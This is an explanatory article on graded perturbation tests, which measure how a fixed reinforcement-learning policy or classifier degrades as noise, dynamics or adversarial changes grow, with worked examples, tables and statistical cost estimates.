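# Graded perturbation tests: measuring how a policy degrades as its environment moves away from training

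## What a graded perturbation test measures

A graded perturbation test measures how a policy performs as its environment moves away from the one it was trained in. A policy is a rule, usually a neural network, that picks an action from what the agent observes. The tester keeps the policy fixed and changes the environment by increasing amounts, for example by adding more and more sensor noise. At each amount, the tester runs the policy many times and averages the reward it collects. The result is a curve of performance against the size of the change.

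Such tests come mostly from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns to act by trial and error. Engineers often train these systems in simulators, where a robot can fall repeatedly without being damaged, but no simulator matches the physical world exactly. Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025) list this mismatch among the reasons why policies trained in idealised environments often fail badly in real use. Their *Robust Gymnasium* is a collection of more than sixty simulated tasks with built-in disturbances.

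### Policies, episodes and returns

Researchers describe the task of such a system as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states (the situations the environment can be in), a set of actions, a transition function and a reward function. The transition function P(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that the environment moves to state s′ after action a in state s. The reward function gives a number at each step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

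For example, a manufacturer might train a robot vacuum cleaner's controller in a simulated flat. The state includes the positions of the robot, the furniture and the squares of floor that are still dirty. The actions are wheel speeds. The transition function determines where the robot ends up after its wheels turn for a tenth of a second on that floor. The reward is one point for each newly cleaned square, minus five for each collision. An episode is one run, from leaving the dock until the battery is empty. The robot doesn't have access to the whole state, and its observation consists of the readings from its distance sensor and bump switch.

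A policy π assigns a probability π(a | o) to each action a, given an observation o. The return of an episode of T steps is the total reward:

G = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T

Many textbook definitions discount rewards so that later ones count for less. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) adopts one that multiplies a reward k steps further ahead by γᵏ, with γ between 0 and 1. Discounting matters mainly for training, and tests of a finished policy commonly report the undiscounted sum.

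### Strength and the degradation curve

Suppose the simulated flat used for training had carpet with a 5-millimetre pile, and a tester now tries piles of 10, 15, 20 and 25 millimetres, changing nothing else. The resulting environments belong to one perturbation axis, a family of environments M_σ indexed by the strength of the perturbation, σ, with the training environment M₀ at zero. Here σ is the extra pile in millimetres. For sensor noise, it is usually the standard deviation of the noise.

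For a fixed policy π, the quantity of interest at each strength is the expected return:

J(π, σ) = E[ r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T ], with π acting in M_σ

The expectation is over everything random in the episode: the starting position, the transitions, the policy's choices and the perturbation itself. Nobody can compute it exactly for a neural network in a physics simulator, so the tester estimates it by running a number of episodes at each of several strengths (the levels of the test) and taking the mean at each level. The plot of J(π, σ) against σ is the degradation curve of π along that axis. If each episode can only succeed or fail, a reward of one for success makes J the success rate.

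A small published case gives an idea of the numbers. Gu and colleagues trained a policy with PPO (proximal policy optimization, a standard training algorithm) to make HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, run forward. They trained it without noise and then added Gaussian noise, either to its observations or to its actions. Wibowo and colleagues tabulate the returns:

| Standard deviation of the noise | Return with noisy observations | Return with noisy actions |
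|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,751 | 5,751 |
| 0.10 | 901 | 3,790 |
| 0.15 | 616 | 3,072 |

At a strength of 0.10, the policy loses 84% of its return when the error is in the sensor readings and 34% when it is in the motor commands. The table does not show that the policy tolerates motor errors better than sensor errors because, as Wibowo and colleagues point out, an error of 0.10 may not be an equally large disturbance in both. Strengths can be compared only along the same axis. The observation curve has only three points, so it shows that most of the fall happens between 0 and 0.10 but not where in that range.

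A policy's score doesn't have to fall as its environment moves away from training, since a change can make the task easier or leave the score the same. In driving results that Wibowo and colleagues compile from RL-ViGen, a benchmark of visual changes, one method scored 98 in mildly altered weather and about 90 in training. The gain may not be real, because they read the training score off a published learning curve, but testers should be prepared for scores that rise before they fall.

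### Where a perturbation can enter

An episode is a loop. The environment produces an observation, the policy turns it into an action, the environment carries out the action and pays a reward, and the loop starts again. A perturbation can enter at five places:

- Observations: the environment is unchanged, but the policy receives a distorted reading õ = o + ε. The vacuum cleaner has dust on its distance sensor.
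- Executed actions: the policy outputs a and the motors carry out ã = a + ε. A drive belt slips.
- Transition dynamics: the same executed action in the same state leads somewhere else. Thicker carpet belongs here, and so do changes in gravity, mass and friction.
- Initial state: the episode begins from an unfamiliar situation, such as a dock in another room.
- Reward: the environment pays differently for the same behaviour.

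Classifications in the literature differ at the edges. Gu and colleagues give executed actions a module of their own. Wibowo and colleagues count action noise as a change in the transition dynamics, because in their notation a is the action before the noise. Formally they are right. For a policy that outputs a, noise on the executed action is indistinguishable from a new transition function

P_σ(s′ | s, a) = E_ε[ P(s′ | s, a + ε) ]

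where the average runs over the noise ε. For someone building a test the separate entry is still useful: a slipping belt and a thick carpet are different faults, and a programmer inserts them at different points in the simulator. The fifth place in the taxonomy of Wibowo and colleagues goes to what they call policy implementation, which covers changes such as lower numerical precision or different hardware. One could grade those as well, but they alter the policy and leave its environment alone.

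Visual changes fall into several categories in the same taxonomy. A new wall colour that stays put for the whole episode changes the initial state, moving lights change the dynamics, and a displaced camera changes the observations. A benchmark that offers "hard visual conditions" as a single level may therefore vary several axes at once.

Unlike other perturbations, a disturbed reward usually cannot change what a fixed policy does, because the policy no longer learns and most policies do not take the reward as an input. Zero-mean reward noise leaves the average return unchanged, and a new reward function only rescores the same behaviour. Published results on "reward noise" nearly always concern learning. In the HalfCheetah experiments, policies trained with reward noise of 0.10 and 0.15 scored 6,812 and 6,351 in a noise-free test, compared with 5,751 for the ordinary policy. These figures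 do not form a degradation curve because, as Wibowo and colleagues note, they compare differently trained policies.

### Noise at every step, or one shift per episode

Two perturbations with the same axis and strength can still be quite different tests if their timing differs. The simulator can draw a fresh disturbance ε_t at every time step, or it can draw one value ε at the start of the episode and hold it until the end.

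If the vacuum cleaner's left wheel runs slightly fast on some steps and slightly slow on others, the errors largely cancel and the robot stays near its course, but if the wheel runs fast by the same amount throughout, the robot drives in a circle. Sensor errors can also vary or stay fixed. Suppose the distance sensor's error has a standard deviation of 5 centimetres while the robot stands still. If the error is drawn independently for each reading, the average of 100 readings has a standard deviation of 5/√100 = 0.5 centimetres. If one error is drawn and held for the whole episode, the standard deviation of the average remains 5 centimetres, however many readings the robot takes. A policy with memory can filter out the independent errors, but it can cope with a fixed offset only by inferring it from something else, such as bumping into a wall that the sensor places further away.

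Some held shifts are not random. The tester sets gravity, or the length of a robot's torso, to a new value and uses it in every episode of that level. Gu and colleagues give the example of changing the torso length from 0.3 to 0.5. If the value varies between episodes, each episode gives only one draw of the perturbation, whereas step-by-step noise gives hundreds, so the tester needs enough episodes to cover the range.

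Disturbances can also come at intermediate intervals. Gu and colleagues had a large language model choose disturbances to a simulated four-legged robot's observations once every 100 or 500 steps. PPO lost more performance at the higher frequency. Frequency therefore matters as well as size, and a tester who wants a curve along one axis has to hold frequency constant or use it as the axis.

### One fixed policy, or a new policy at each strength

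In a good number of published plots of performance against some measure of difficulty, each point belongs to a different policy, so these plots are not degradation curves, although they look like them.

*MDP Playground* (Rajan, Borja Diaz and colleagues, 2019) presents small artificial environments in which a researcher can set one source of difficulty at a time: how long a reward arrives after the action that earned it, how many action sequences earn a reward, or how often the environment jumps to a wrong state. To study delayed rewards, the paper trained DQN, an algorithm that learns to estimate the value of each action, from scratch at five delay settings with ten random seeds each. The 50 training runs took about 35 seconds each on one laptop core, or roughly half an hour in total. Because each run trained a new policy at its own delay setting, the experiment measured how well DQN learns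 under delay, but not how a policy trained without delay performs when delay is added.

Here π_α is a policy trained at strength α. A graded perturbation test measures J(π₀, σ), with training at zero and testing at every strength. A retraining experiment such as that of Rajan and colleagues measures J(π_σ, σ), with training and testing at the same strength. The reward-noise figures for HalfCheetah are J(π_σ, 0), with training at strength σ and testing at zero. The first two quantities are equal at σ = 0 but can differ at other strengths. Rajan and colleagues found that changing the time unit, the length of time for which one action lasts, improved results on some complex control tasks by as much as 100% over the default. Those agents had trained with the new unit. For an agent trained under the default, each action would last too long or too short, so there is little reason to expect the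 same gain.

Gu and colleagues call an evaluation "in-training" when the disturbance is present in both training and testing, and "post-training" when it appears only in testing. The standard algorithms they tested degraded under both, but faster in post-training evaluation. An in-training curve therefore tends to overestimate how well a policy will perform under a disturbance it has never trained with. Retrained policies are still useful alongside a graded test because they provide a reference curve that helps distinguish a harder environment from a failing policy.

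"Fixed" means that the policy's parameters stay the same throughout the test. A policy with memory may still adjust its behaviour within an episode, and any resulting gain counts towards its score. The test excludes continued training. Wibowo and colleagues changed a grid world after 250 episodes and let three algorithms keep learning for another 150, so they measured recovery, a different property. DQN recovered best from a change that made the obstacles move, and the same change harmed PPO most.

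### Older tests of the same form

Toxicologists have long plotted curves of this kind by giving groups of animals increasing doses of a substance, with a control group at dose zero, and measuring the effect at each dose. In *Guidance on the use of the benchmark dose approach in risk assessment*, written for the European Food Safety Authority, More, Bampidis and colleagues (2022) require a range of doses with effects of different sizes, so that the data cover both the lower and the higher part of the curve. *MetaboAnalyst 6.0*, which describes software for such data, sets the minimum at a control group and three dose groups. The HalfCheetah table would not meet that minimum because it has only two strengths above zero.

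Toxicology's summary figures also apply to graded tests. *Improving Toxicity Assessment of Pesticide Mixtures* defines the EC50 as the concentration that inhibits the measured quantity by 50% compared with the control group. The counterpart in a graded test is a threshold strength, the perturbation strength at which the return first falls below half its value at zero. An older figure, the no-observed-adverse-effect level, is the highest tested dose without evidence of harm. More and colleagues prefer an estimate from a fitted curve, partly because the older figure depends on which doses the experimenter chose and tends to be higher in studies with small groups. A tester who runs five episodes per level and reports the highest strength with "no significant drop" faces the same problems.

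Psychophysics, the study of how sensation depends on physical stimuli, is closer still, since there a single observer goes through all the levels, as a policy does. An early landmark is the work of Hecht, Shlaer and Pirenne (1942), who found that a person under the best conditions can detect a flash of between 54 and 148 quanta of blue-green light at the surface of the eye. In the method of constant stimuli, the experimenter fixes a set of intensities in advance and presents a block of trials at each; a staircase procedure, which the *ISCEV and IPS guideline for the full-field stimulus test (FST)* lists as an alternative, raises and lowers the intensity as the test proceeds. Wichmann and Hill, in *The psychometric function I*, write the resulting curve as

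ψ(x) = γ + (1 − γ − λ) F(x)

where x is the intensity and F an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. (This γ has nothing to do with discounting.) The lower limit γ is the score from pure guessing, and λ is the rate of lapses, errors that an observer makes however strong the stimulus is. A degradation curve usually runs the other way, from good performance to bad, but it has both limits too: the score that a policy picking actions at random would get, and the failures that occur even in the training environment. Leaving out the second can distort a fit badly. In an example from Wichmann and Hill, one wrong answer in a block of 50 at the strongest stimulus cut the fitted slope from 1.045 to 0.560 when they held λ at zero. With λ free to vary within a narrow range, the slope came out at 1.062.

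## Why test a range of strengths instead of one changed environment

A tester could try the policy in a single changed environment, such as one thicker carpet or one amount of sensor noise. This takes fewer tests than measuring a curve and gives a number that is easy to compare. However, the comparison may come out differently at another strength, and the tester can't tell this from a single number. Researchers have studied this problem most fully in image classifiers, which are networks that assign a picture to a category.

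### Robustness curves

Much of this research concerns adversarial perturbations, which are changes to an image, often too small for a person to notice, that an attacker computes in order to make the classifier wrong. The strength ε is the largest change the attacker may make. Papers commonly report the error at one chosen ε. Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, called such figures "point-wise" measures and proposed plotting the error as a function of ε instead. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, define the robustness curve of a classifier f as

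R(ε) = P( some x′ exists with d(x, x′) ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ y )

where x is a randomly drawn image, y its correct label and d a measure of distance between images. R(ε) is the share of images that the classifier gets wrong when the attacker makes the most harmful change of size ε or less. Because it plots errors, the curve rises where a degradation curve would fall. It also never comes back down, since every change allowed at one strength is allowed at all larger ones. The average return under random noise has no such guarantee.

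Risse and colleagues illustrate the problem using two classifiers that both sort a toy data set perfectly. One has a smooth boundary between the categories and the other a squiggly one. At strength ε, the smooth classifier has an error of 0.5 and the squiggly one has an error of 0. At 2ε, the smooth classifier's error is still 0.5, but the squiggly one's has risen to 1. Someone could therefore make either classifier look more robust by choosing which strength to test.

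They also prove that for any two finite sets of positive strengths with no member in common, there is a data distribution and a pair of classifiers such that one classifier has lower error at every strength in the first set and the other has lower error at every strength in the second.

The proof needs only points on a line. Put all points with label 0 on the left and all points with label 1 on the right, with a wide gap between them. Classifier A has its boundary at the left edge of the gap and classifier B at the right edge, so both are perfectly accurate. Perturbations smaller than the gap can fool A only by pushing left-hand points over its boundary, and B only by pushing right-hand points over its boundary. Whoever places the points can therefore shape the two curves independently. Suppose 40% of the data lies 1.5 units from A's boundary, 20% lies 0.5 units from B's, and the remaining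 40% lies 2.5 units from B's:

| Strength | Error of A | Error of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

A is better at strength 1, B at 2 and A again at 3, and more groups of points would produce more crossings. Even a graded test would miss the reversal at 2 if its levels were 1 and 3, because A is ahead at both. In principle, any finite list of levels could miss a reversal.

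### Reversals between real classifiers

The theorem shows that reversals can happen, but not that they are common. Risse and colleagues therefore compared published classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten categories. The attack could change every colour value of every pixel by up to ε, where 1/255 is one step on the usual brightness scale. They found these error rates:

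| Training method | ε = 1/255 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.60 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Adversarial training | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| KW | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| MMR + AT | 0.42 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| MMR-UNIV | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.91 |

Adversarial training means training on attacked images. KW uses a loss function designed for robustness, and the two MMR methods push the classifier's boundaries away from the training images. At 1/255, adversarial training beats KW by 5 points, but it trails KW by 11 at 4/255 and by 19 at 8/255. All three strengths lie within the range that papers on CIFAR-10 normally use. The classifiers were small and their developers had optimised them against different attacks, so the table doesn't show which training method is better in general. The errors are lower bounds, because a stronger attack might fool the classifiers on more images.

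Risse and colleagues counted the perturbation strengths reported in 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three leading conferences in 2019 and 2020. Twelve papers used a single strength, five used a few, and five used many. Three of those last five analysed randomized smoothing, a defence that already yields a safe distance for each image.

RobustBench, a widely used leaderboard, still ranks classifiers at one reference strength, as Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) note in *Adversarial Frontiers*. When they recomputed the ranking at ten strengths, 17 of 20 CIFAR-10 classifiers moved by at least five places under ℓ2, the ordinary Euclidean distance. Some of these moves probably involve near-ties, because each test used only 1,000 images, which gives an accuracy near 70% a standard error of about 1.5 points. Under ℓ∞, the per-pixel limit in the table above, Scionis and colleagues found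 only one pair of classifiers that changed order beyond the reference strength.

Curves cross when the classifier or policy that starts higher also falls faster. *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (2025), a study of image models under noise, analyses changes of rank in this way. If two accuracies start at p₁ and p₂ and fall in straight lines with slopes ρ₁ and ρ₂, they meet at

σ* = (p₁ − p₂) / (ρ₁ − ρ₂)

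If one model starts at 95% and loses 6 points per unit of strength, and another starts at 85% and loses 2 points per unit, their scores are equal at σ* = 10/4 = 2.5. Training for robustness can produce this trade-off between starting score and rate of decline. In *Reliable Virtual Sensing* (2026), adversarial training noticeably increased the error on clean data of a model that estimates heart rate from sensor data, but the error then grew more slowly as the sensor faults became more severe. For tyre temperatures, the same training barely increased the error on clean data, so there was little trade-off.

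Even a full curve depends on how the tester measures strength. In the 2026 comparison, one classifier ranked first under the per-pixel limit but in the bottom half under each of the three other distance measures. Göpfert and colleagues proved that switching between the usual distance measures only stretches or compresses the curve for linear classifiers, but can change its shape for other classifiers.

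### Evidence from policies and language models

The evidence for reinforcement learning is thinner, and it often concerns random disturbances rather than worst-case ones. Robustness curves carry over easily to this setting, and *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs* (Levene and Harris, 2026) applies them to random noise. It is less clear whether rankings reverse as often.

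*Reinforcement Learning with Simple Sequence Priors* (2023) tested four agents for 50 episodes at each of several levels of observation noise. Without noise, SAC, a standard training algorithm, generally did better than two of the others, but at the highest noise level it was only about equal to them. The fourth agent led at every level. The algorithm in *DR-SAC* (2025) came first at every tested change of mass but only at "most levels" of wind, so a test at one wind strength could have ranked another algorithm first. The method proposed in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) beat both rivals at every attack strength tested, so a test at any one of those strengths would also have ranked it first.

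For language models, *Brittlebench* (2026) reports that one perturbation of the prompt changed the ranking of six models in 63% of cases. Even a swap between two closely ranked models counts as a change. The study also varied the number of typos and stray characters in each prompt, and the performance of two large models declined unevenly across the types of error.

### Ceiling and floor effects

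A single level can also give nearly the same score to policies with quite different tolerances. This happens when the perturbation is so weak that every policy scores about as well as it did in training (a ceiling effect), or so strong that every policy scores about as badly as one that acts at random (a floor effect).

In tests by Scionis and colleagues, three CIFAR-10 classifiers all had 0.0% accuracy at the reference strength for per-pixel changes, so accuracy at that strength could not distinguish them. The same three scored 1.3, 10.3 and 13.5 on a measure that uses the whole curve, where 100 means matching the best result that any tested classifier achieved on each image. All three are weak, but two withstand small perturbations much better than the other.

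It is hard to know in advance which perturbation strength will be informative. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization*, tested language-model agents after storing their weights at lower numerical precision. This changes the policy rather than its environment, but the difficulty is the same. At 6 bits per weight, an ordinarily trained agent's success on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text form, fell only from 87.6% to 87.0%, which left almost no loss for a more robust method to prevent. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the ordinary agent fell from 57.0% to 45.2% at the same precision, while an agent trained with the paper's method scored 55.7%. At 4 bits, all the methods scored below 10% on WebShop, which made the comparison much less informative. Only the 6-bit WebShop test separated the methods well, and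 even there the ordinary agent's score varied by about 9 points between training runs.

A range of strengths helps only if some levels noticeably lower performance without reducing it to nearly zero. When *GEM* (2026) scaled the body masses of simulated robots, the performance of every method, including a simple imitation baseline, fell to nearly zero on the AntMaze navigation tasks. The paper concluded that the test was uninformative on those tasks. In *RobustExplain* (2026), robustness scores for language models that explain recommendations fell only from 0.538 to 0.526 over five levels of noise, so testing just the first and last levels would have shown nearly as much.

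### Fitting a model to the tested strength

If developers know the test strength, they can tune a model to it, deliberately or not. Suppose a training method moves a classifier's boundaries until most images are slightly more than the standard perturbation size, ε, away from them. The error at ε will be low, but a slightly larger perturbation will make the classifier mislabel many images.

Risse and colleagues plotted curves for models trained with MMR + AT on four image collections. On two of them, handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, the slope changed at roughly ε = 0.1, the strength for which the developers had optimised those models. Risse and colleagues say the bend "could be a sign of overfitting", though a bend by itself cannot establish the cause. It is still a reason to look more closely at that strength, and a test at 0.1 alone would not have revealed it.

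Policies could specialise in the same way. In *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026) trained policies against attacks whose strength varied with the situation, so that part of the reward always remained achievable. At intermediate settings of the method, these policies coped with a wide range of strengths and did better than policies trained against attacks of one fixed strength. The comparison doesn't establish that the fixed-strength policies performed best near their training strength. Checking this requires testing at strengths above and below it.

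Reinforcement learning researchers still use single test values. One set-up in *RobustRLlib* (2026), a software library and benchmark, varies contact friction between 0.2 and 1.1 during training and tests at 0.1. It also varies the mass of the robot's links between 0.7 and 1.3 times the normal value and tests at 1.5 times. Developers who know the test values could widen their training ranges just enough to include them, and their scores would no longer measure how the policy copes with unfamiliar conditions.

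### When the deployment condition is known

A single test condition is enough if it is the only one the policy will ever meet, and if it is known and stays fixed. For example, if a cleaning robot will work only in a building where every carpet has a 12-millimetre pile, it can be tested at 12 millimetres, and its score at 25 millimetres is irrelevant.

It also holds, to some extent, when conditions vary. Let q(σ) be the share of episodes in which the robot will meet strength σ. Its average performance in use is then

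Σ q(σ) J(π, σ)

and a tester who knows q can draw a strength from it for each episode and average the results, without plotting a curve. But the average is valid only for that q. Suppose the robot cleans successfully on 90% of runs on thin carpet and 40% on thick carpet. A customer with nine thin carpets for every thick one gets 85%, and a customer with equal numbers gets 65%. A tester with both success rates can work out either figure, while one who has only the 85% cannot work out the other. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), a benchmark for robot policies, makes a similar point about its overall score, which gives each type of perturbation equal weight: a robot that often suffers communication delays may need different weights from one that works in poor light. It also recommends plotting severity curves to distinguish failures already present at the mildest setting from those that worsen as severity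 increases.

Nearby strengths matter too, because engineers rarely know a condition exactly. Two policies may both succeed on 80% of runs on 12-millimetre carpet, while on 14-millimetre carpet one succeeds on 75% and the other on only 20%. That difference matters if the building's owner replaces the carpet or if someone measured it badly.

The evaluator still has to judge which strengths on a curve are relevant, especially when two curves cross. For images, Risse and colleagues suggest looking at how far apart the categories are. Under the per-pixel measure, which runs from 0 to 1, the closest two images from different categories differed by 0.88 among the handwritten digits they examined, but by only 0.07 among the traffic signs. A perturbation of 0.3 is therefore a reasonable test for digits, but it can turn some traffic signs into others, and no classifier could label both correctly.

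### What a range costs in precision and computing time

With a fixed number of episodes, more levels mean fewer episodes at each. If a policy succeeds with probability p, the standard error of its measured success rate after n independent episodes is

√( p(1 − p) / n )

If a policy's success rate is p = 0.8, testing it for 500 episodes at one level gives a standard error of √(0.16/500) = 0.018, or 1.8 percentage points. Dividing the episodes equally among five levels leaves 100 for each, and the standard error at a level with the same success rate is √(0.16/100) = 0.040, or 4.0 points. When two policies are tested separately, the standard error of the difference between them is √2 times larger, which is 2.5 points for the single-level test and 5.7 points at each level of the graded test. A true difference of 5 points is therefore about two standard errors in the single-level test but less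 than one at any level of the graded test.

The episodes still count towards the overall result. If success is near 80% at all five levels, their average has a standard error of 4.0/√5 = 1.8 points, the same as before. The estimate at each strength is less precise, but the tester learns how performance changes between strengths.

With 100 episodes per level, large changes are still easy to see but small reversals are easy to miss. A fall from 80% to 50% between two levels has a standard error of 6.4 points. If Risse and colleagues had used only 100 images per level, with a separate sample for each classifier, KW's 19-point lead at 8/255 would have been more than three standard errors. The 5-point lead of adversarial training at 1/255 would have been less than one, and they could easily have missed that the order reversed. They had the full test set of 10,000 images, but people testing robots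 seldom have as many episodes.

If the curve were a straight line, the scores at zero and one other level would be enough to determine it. *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* found nearly straight accuracy curves in the range it tested. For the HalfCheetah policy with noisy observations, however, a straight line between the returns at noise levels 0 and 0.15 gives about 2,330 at 0.10, more than twice the measured 901.

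Computing time is a more serious obstacle when the test looks for worst-case disturbances. In *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers trained three kinds of attacker separately against each policy. Running all three against one method in one environment took about 1,382 CPU-hours, so repeating this at five strengths would take about 6,900. Random noise and altered friction need no trained attacker, so testing more strengths only requires running more episodes.

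For image classifiers, some attacks avoid most of the repeated testing by searching for the smallest change to each image that fools the classifier. The sizes of these changes give the classifier's accuracy at every strength. Scionis and colleagues save more time by first using only a third of the full computing budget. If a new classifier's accuracy curve is already below an established one's at every strength, they can reject the new classifier, because further searching can only find smaller successful changes and lower its curve.

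The same shortcut doesn't work for average returns, because extra episodes can move an estimate up or down. A tester can still divide the episodes unevenly. For example, 50 episodes at each of five strengths give a rough curve, with a standard error of 5.7 points where the success rate is 80%. The tester can then run the other 250 at the strength that matters most for the decision, which gives a fresh estimate with a standard error of 2.5 points at the same success rate.

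## Choosing what to perturb and defining its strength

A measure of perturbation strength is useful only if the tester can say what changes in the environment as it increases. For carpet pile this is simple, because the measure is a length in millimetres. Transition probabilities in a game have no such natural scale, so the tester has to construct one, and how they construct it affects what "stronger" means.

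### Adding noise to the transition function

Bono, Madan and colleagues (2025), in *The Indoor-Training Effect*, perturbed the transition probabilities directly. They built simplified versions of three Atari games (Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout) and added random noise to them, in order to compare agents trained with and without that noise. Their method has four steps:

1. List all the states. A state is an arrangement of the game's pieces on a grid, and the program finds the possible arrangements by following every move that each piece could make.
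2. Compute the transition probabilities. The pieces move independently, so the program multiplies their probabilities. If Pac-Man moves right with certainty and a ghost moves up or right with probability 0.5 each, two next states have probability 0.5 and all the others have probability 0.
3. Draw a random number δ from a normal distribution for every entry in the table, including the zeros, and add it.
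4. Rescale each row so that its entries sum to 1.

The formula for the last two steps is

p̃ᵢⱼ = ( |S| pᵢⱼ + δᵢⱼ ) / ( |S| + Σₖ δᵢₖ )

where pᵢⱼ is the original probability of moving from state i to state j under a given action, and |S| is the number of states. Suppose there are four states and the action always leads to state 1:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original probability p | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
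| Draw δ | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 4p + δ | 4.05 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Divided by 4 + 0.25 | 0.953 | 0.024 | 0.005 | 0.019 |

The action now leads somewhere else about 5% of the time.

The factor |S| keeps the noise from outweighing the original probabilities in large games. Suppose a game has 1,000 states, one next state was originally certain, and every noise draw is 0.05. Without the factor, that state would have a weight of 1.05 and the other 999 a combined weight of about 50, so the original state's probability would fall to 2%. With the factor, it would be 95%.

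All four draws in the table are positive, but a normal distribution with mean zero produces negative numbers half the time. If the second draw were −0.10 instead of 0.10, the formula would give (1.000, −0.025, 0.005, 0.020), and a probability cannot be negative. A row with three zeros has a one-in-eight chance of avoiding negative entries, and a row with a hundred zeros has almost none. Bono and colleagues do not explain how their program handles negative entries in the paper or its supplement, so anyone reproducing the environments would have to check the released code. A diagram in the 2025 paper labels the noise with a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1, which would make only about 2% of the draws negative, but the list of experiments gives a mean of 0.

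The missing rule affects how strong the perturbation is. A programmer could either set negative entries to zero or use the absolute value of each draw, and then rescale. In a large game, setting negative entries to zero sends about 4% of steps to previously impossible states when the standard deviation is 0.1, and about 17% when it is 0.5. Using absolute values raises these figures to about 7% and 29%. With no correction, positive and negative draws would largely cancel over many games, so the average transition probabilities would hardly change.

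Bono and colleagues call their two main noise levels N(0, 0.1) and N(0, 0.5), where the second number is the standard deviation. The earlier version of the paper, *Look Around!* (Bono, Madan and colleagues, 2024), writes the distribution as N(μ, σ), and a figure legend in the later version labels the levels σ = 0.1 and σ = 0.5. Many textbooks put the variance in second place, which would make the standard deviations 0.32 and 0.71.

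The program draws new noise before each game and keeps it until the game ends, so each noise strength corresponds to a collection of environments. Many of these are physically impossible. In one example from Bono and colleagues, Pac-Man and the ghost can both land in the right-hand corners of the grid in a single step. MIT's *New training approach could help AI agents perform better in uncertain conditions*, a news article about the research, acknowledges that the noise did not create realistic games and that more noise made ghosts more likely to teleport.

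The method also needs a table of every transition, which limits it to small games. On an open 10 × 10 grid, Pac-Man and one ghost can be arranged in 10,000 ways. Ten food pellets, each either eaten or not, raise the number of states to about 10 million, and the table for four actions then has about 4 × 10¹⁴ entries. The noise makes almost every entry non-zero, so a program can't store only the few moves that would normally be possible from each state. No finite table can list every transition for a robot whose joint angles vary continuously.

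### Mixtures and random actions

Four other constructions avoid the full table:

| Construction | What strength means | Physically possible? | Works with large state spaces? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing two transition functions | Probability that a step follows the new function | Each step is, if both functions are realistic, but a sequence of steps may not be | Yes, if both simulators can continue from the same state |
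| Replacing actions at random | Probability of replacement | Yes, if the robot could carry out the random actions | Yes |
| Scaled sensor noise | Size of the error relative to each sensor's normal variation | The world is unchanged, but some readings may be impossible | Yes |
| Changing a physical parameter | Its value, or its ratio to the training value | Usually, within limits | Yes |

A mixture combines the training transition function P₀ with another one, P₁:

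P_λ = (1 − λ) P₀ + λ P₁

In practice, the simulator uses P₁ with probability λ at each step and P₀ otherwise. One of Bono and colleagues' Pong variants works this way. The computer's paddle follows the ball with probability p and moves at random the rest of the time, so p corresponds to λ. When p = 1, the paddle never loses.

A mixture of two environments is not always halfway between them. If P₀ describes a carpet with a 5-millimetre pile and P₁ one with a 25-millimetre pile, λ = 0.5 describes a floor that switches between the two many times a second, not a 15-millimetre carpet. A tester who wants 15 millimetres has to simulate it directly.

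The simulator must also choose between P₀ and P₁ at every step. If it chooses only once per episode, the expected return is (1 − λ) J(π, P₀) + λ J(π, P₁). This is a straight line between the two endpoints, so testing intermediate levels would add no information.

Noise injection is itself close to a mixture. Averaged over many draws, and after negative entries are corrected, it adds about the same probability to every impossible next state. A tester could get nearly the same perturbation by making the game jump to a random state with a fixed probability. This requires a way to pick random states but no table of transitions. The results would differ mainly when a game returned to a state it had visited, because noise injection keeps the same draws throughout the game.

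Random actions are a mixture in which P₁ ignores the policy's choice. Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026), in *MAVRL*, used them in small grid worlds to test reward functions learned from human feedback. They retrained policies during these tests, so their results are not degradation curves, but the same perturbation can be applied to a fixed policy. With probability p_rand, the environment replaces the chosen action with one of the others, each equally likely:

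- the chosen action happens with probability 1 − p_rand
- each other action happens with probability p_rand / (|A| − 1)

where |A| is the number of actions. The grid worlds have five actions, so at p_rand = 0.8 every action has probability 0.2 and the policy no longer has any influence. Above 0.8, the chosen action becomes less likely than each of the others, and a policy would do better by choosing actions it does not want. Baur and colleagues therefore stop at 0.8. With only two actions, the same point comes at 0.5.

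Other experimenters draw the replacement from all actions, including the one the policy chose. With five actions, a replacement probability of 0.4 then leaves the chosen action with a probability of 0.6 + 0.4/5 = 0.68, compared with 0.60 under the definition in *MAVRL*. Two papers could therefore both report "40% random actions" for perturbations of different strengths. Reporting the probability that the chosen action is executed avoids this confusion.

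The effect of a per-step probability also depends on how long a step lasts. If a robot acts 10 times a second, a replacement probability of 0.05 means it takes a random action every two seconds on average. If it acts 100 times a second, it takes an average of five random actions a second, but each lasts only a hundredth of a second and may have little effect.

### Sensor noise and physical parameters

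A robot's sensors often report in different units. The vacuum cleaner might measure distances that vary by 80 centimetres and a wheel speed that varies by 4 centimetres per second. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 2 to both would barely affect the distances but would make the wheel speed hard to read. A tester can instead scale the noise:

õᵢ = oᵢ + σ cᵢ εᵢ

where cᵢ is the standard deviation of sensor i's readings during ordinary operation and εᵢ is a random draw with standard deviation 1. At σ = 0.1, the distance reading has a typical error of 8 centimetres and the wheel-speed reading one of 0.4 centimetres per second.

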